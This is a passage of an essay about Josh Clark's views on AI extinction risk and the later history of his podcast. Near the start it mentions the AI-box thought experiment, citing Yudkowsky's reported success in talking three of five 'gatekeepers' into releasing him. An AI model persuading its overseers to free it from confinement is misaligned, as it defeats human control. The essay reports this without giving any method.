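Tyson's own answer was asteroids, because a large enough one would kill everybody and destroy the AI too, but he almost immediately dropped it and said he liked Clark's better. He had changed his mind about AI earlier, not because of Clark's arguments but while listening to Sam Harris's podcast, over the question of whether an AI locked in a box could talk its way out. Until then he had assumed that somebody could shoot a machine that got out of hand. Afterward he believed that the AI "gets out every time".

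The best-known experiments on the question had more mixed results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, played the AI in five conversations with people who were determined to keep him confined. By his own account, he persuaded three of them to let him out and failed with the other two. He has kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can study how he did it. Still, it is unsettling that a human could succeed three times out of five.

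Asteroids also seem much less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, the most frequent guest in Clark's series, put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and about one in ten from AI. The first estimate draws on astronomers' surveys of objects near Earth, but the second is Ord's personal judgment, so the ratio between them is not a measurement. Even if Ord overestimated the risk from AI a thousandfold, it would still be greater than his estimate for asteroids.

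Clark didn't want people to ignore ordinary dangers. When Tyson remarked that gamma ray bursts were rare enough that people would do better to buckle their seatbelts, Clark agreed about the seatbelts and said that people could think about remote threats at the same time.

His remark that humanity had "a very low chance" of reaching technological maturity safely came near the end, after a listener asked how to foster peace. Clark answered that peace seems to come from the institutions people build, and that moral progress has accompanied growing contact between people around the world. He gave the forecast soon after calling himself deeply hopeful. The two statements are compatible if his hope was about what people are capable of. He expected that if humanity made it through, it would be much more peaceful.

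The forecast is gloomier than Ord's, though. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, which leaves a five in six chance of avoiding one. "Very low" is far below that, although the two forecasts aren't strictly comparable because technological maturity might take longer than a century.

### Could superintelligence arrive at any time?

Another listener asked whether the technological singularity was near, and Tyson narrowed the question to how soon AI would be in charge. Clark said he didn't know and that nobody could predict it. He added that all the components already existed, that they might simply fall into place, and that "it could happen at any time".

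Clark reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, it could conceivably happen at any moment, but that doesn't follow. In 1900 it was possible that people would one day walk on the moon, but they couldn't have done it in 1901. Clark needed the stronger claim that nothing important was missing in February 2019. In fact, the AI systems of the following years took much more computing power, new training methods and a great deal of deliberate work by large teams.

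Superintelligence had not arrived by late 2026, but AI has advanced so quickly since the interview that Clark's view has held up better than that of people who dismissed the whole subject in 2019. He could have made the more modest claim that work on safety should start early because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. That was a good argument then, and it didn't require all the pieces to be in place already.

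Clark also told Tyson that the singularity is the point at which machines become both self-aware and superintelligent. The definition doesn't need self-awareness, because a machine could pursue a goal with enormous skill without experiencing anything, and Clark's own argument about friendliness applies equally to such a machine. Including self-awareness recalls films in which a computer becomes conscious, and listeners who doubt that this can happen may then conclude that they have nothing to worry about.

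### What happened around 2006

Clark was more accurate about the history, although he seems to have merged two events. He told Tyson that AI research "shot off like a rocket" once people began creating neural networks that could learn on their own, and that this turning point came very quietly in about 2006.

That year, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published an important method for training neural networks with many layers, which had been very difficult. A network learns by working back from its errors and adjusting the connections in each layer, but in a deep network the correction often faded before it reached the early layers. The three researchers instead trained the layers one at a time, with each learning to find patterns in the output of the layer below without labeled data. They then adjusted the network as a whole. Few people outside the field noticed, so Clark's "quietly"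 is fair.

Neural networks took off later, in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered one in a contest for recognizing objects in photographs. It got about 15 percent of the test images wrong, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. The winning network learned from more than a million labeled photographs, using graphics chips that made the calculations fast enough to be practical. It didn't use the layer-by-layer method of 2006.

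Data and computing power had at least as much to do with AI's faster progress as the quiet breakthrough did. This doesn't weaken Clark's argument, which needs only the fact that progress had sped up.

### The follow-up series

When a listener asked how to keep up with research on existential risk, Clark recommended the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on these risks, and its podcast. He also said he was planning a follow-up to his own ten episodes, which would be "a lot more podcast-y, a weekly kind of thing". He had already started a hashtag to continue the discussion.

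The weekly program seems never to have appeared, and The End of the World still consists of the ten episodes from 2018. The most likely explanation is that Clark lacked the time. Those ten episodes had taken him more than a year, and for a weekly program he would have had to read new academic papers constantly while he and Bryant were already studying about a hundred other subjects a year.

The series has stayed as it was in 2018, while its subject has changed a great deal. Clark recorded the biotechnology episode before the Covid-19 pandemic and the AI episode four years before ChatGPT. The listener had also asked about the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's base at Oxford, which closed in April 2024. The series is still a decent introduction to the arguments, but new listeners will need to look elsewhere for the current state of the technology.

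### The book

Clark's next big project returned to general knowledge. He and Bryant wrote *Stuff You Should Know: An Incomplete Compendium of Mostly Interesting Things* with Nils Parker, and Flatiron published it in November 2020. Its chapters cover unrelated subjects, including mezcal, cyanide pills and the history of income tax. Clark, who had recently spent more than a year on a single-topic project of his own, later told Publishers Weekly that he didn't think it had even occurred to him and Bryant to write a book about one topic.

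Two chapters show the book's range. "Do(ugh)nuts" starts with the question of why the word has two spellings and becomes a history of America since the 19th century. "Trillionaires" discusses AI in connection with enormous fortunes and the amount of money in the world, rather than with extinction, a subject Clark might naturally have returned to in a book.

Holt published the children's version, *Stuff Kids Should Know*, on 1 August 2023 at $19.99. Clark and Bryant dropped the chapters on mezcal, cyanide and income tax, added a few things to make the book more fun, and avoided puns. Bryant said surprisingly little else had to change. Clark, who describes his humor as very dry, was glad to make it even drier, reasoning that children understand dry humor perfectly well.

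The books went through more checking than the podcast does. Clark said of the episodes, "The first take is what you hear." For the children's book, the two hosts worked on fact-checking with Parker and Mark Podesta, an editor at Holt, and Clark said they wanted to get to the bottom of every topic. Brief endnotes refer readers to the podcast episodes on which the chapters are based.

The Publishers Weekly article gives no sales figures, and because it is an interview, it doesn't show what critics thought of either book. The children's edition suggests that the original sold fairly well, since a publisher has little reason to adapt a book that sold poorly.

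### The show from 2019 to 2026

The show had released more than 2,000 episodes by 2026 and still regularly appeared in the top ten of the Apple and Spotify podcast charts. It releases four episodes a week, usually including one rerun. That fits with the three a week that Publishers Weekly reported in 2023.

The magazine's total of "more than 1,500 episodes" is harder to reconcile with that rate. The show had 1,100 episodes in October 2018, so three new ones a week would have brought it past 1,800 by the summer of 2023, and two a week to about 1,600. The magazine may have left out the shorter episodes, or Clark and Bryant may have given it an outdated round number.

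Downloads are harder to track. At the 30 million a month that iHeartMedia reported in January 2019, the show's total would have grown from one billion to about 3.8 billion by December 2026. But that assumes a constant rate for almost eight years, and podcast audiences usually change over that long a period.

In July 2021 Hasbro released a *Stuff You Should Know* edition of the board game Trivial Pursuit, with 600 questions drawn from the episodes. Players who get stuck can use various kinds of help, including one called "Stuff You Should Skip".

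In late 2025 iHeartMedia agreed to put video versions of 15 podcasts exclusively on Netflix, while keeping the audio rights. Stuff You Should Know was one of the popular iHeartMedia podcasts missing from the agreement, according to TheWrap's *Netflix and iHeartMedia Strike Exclusive Video Podcast Deal for 15 Shows*. The agreement did include three other podcasts that began at HowStuffWorks: Stuff They Don't Want You to Know, Stuff You Missed in History Class and Stuff To Blow Your Mind.

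iHeartMedia later added more shows, including Martha Stewart's. Mamola, writing for the trade site Barrett Media, put the new total at 18 and named 17 of them, without Stuff You Should Know. It would be strange to leave out one of the company's best-known podcasts if it were the eighteenth. The show's YouTube channel carries only the audio of its episodes, so for most purposes people still listen to Clark and Bryant and don't watch them.

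### AI as a research problem

Clark and Bryant were guests on Part-Time Genius, another general-knowledge podcast, in an episode called "Being Curious for a Living", which Apple's page for Clark dates to 24 October 2025. Clark complained that the AI summaries in search results were often wrong and that pages written by AI had made research harder.

This is a serious problem for the way he and Bryant work. Their separate research catches mistakes only if they read different sources. If each of them finds a page that an AI system wrote from the same faulty material, they will bring the same error to the studio and treat their agreement as confirmation. A second website making the same claim was never proof, but writing one used to take a person some effort.

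Clark's 2025 complaint that AI gets facts wrong has little to do with his 2019 worry about extinction, which concerned a future machine far more capable than any person. He could consistently believe both. A bad search summary doesn't show that superintelligence is far away, nor is it an early case of the catastrophe he described to Tyson, since nobody has lost control of an AI. At most, it is a small example of companies releasing AI widely before it is reliable.

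Clark doesn't appear to have publicly restated or revised his view of AI and extinction since the StarTalk interview, though he may well have mentioned it in passing in the hundreds of hours of conversation he has recorded since then. The weekly program that would have required him to keep that view up to date never came out, and his clearest statement of it is now almost eight years old.
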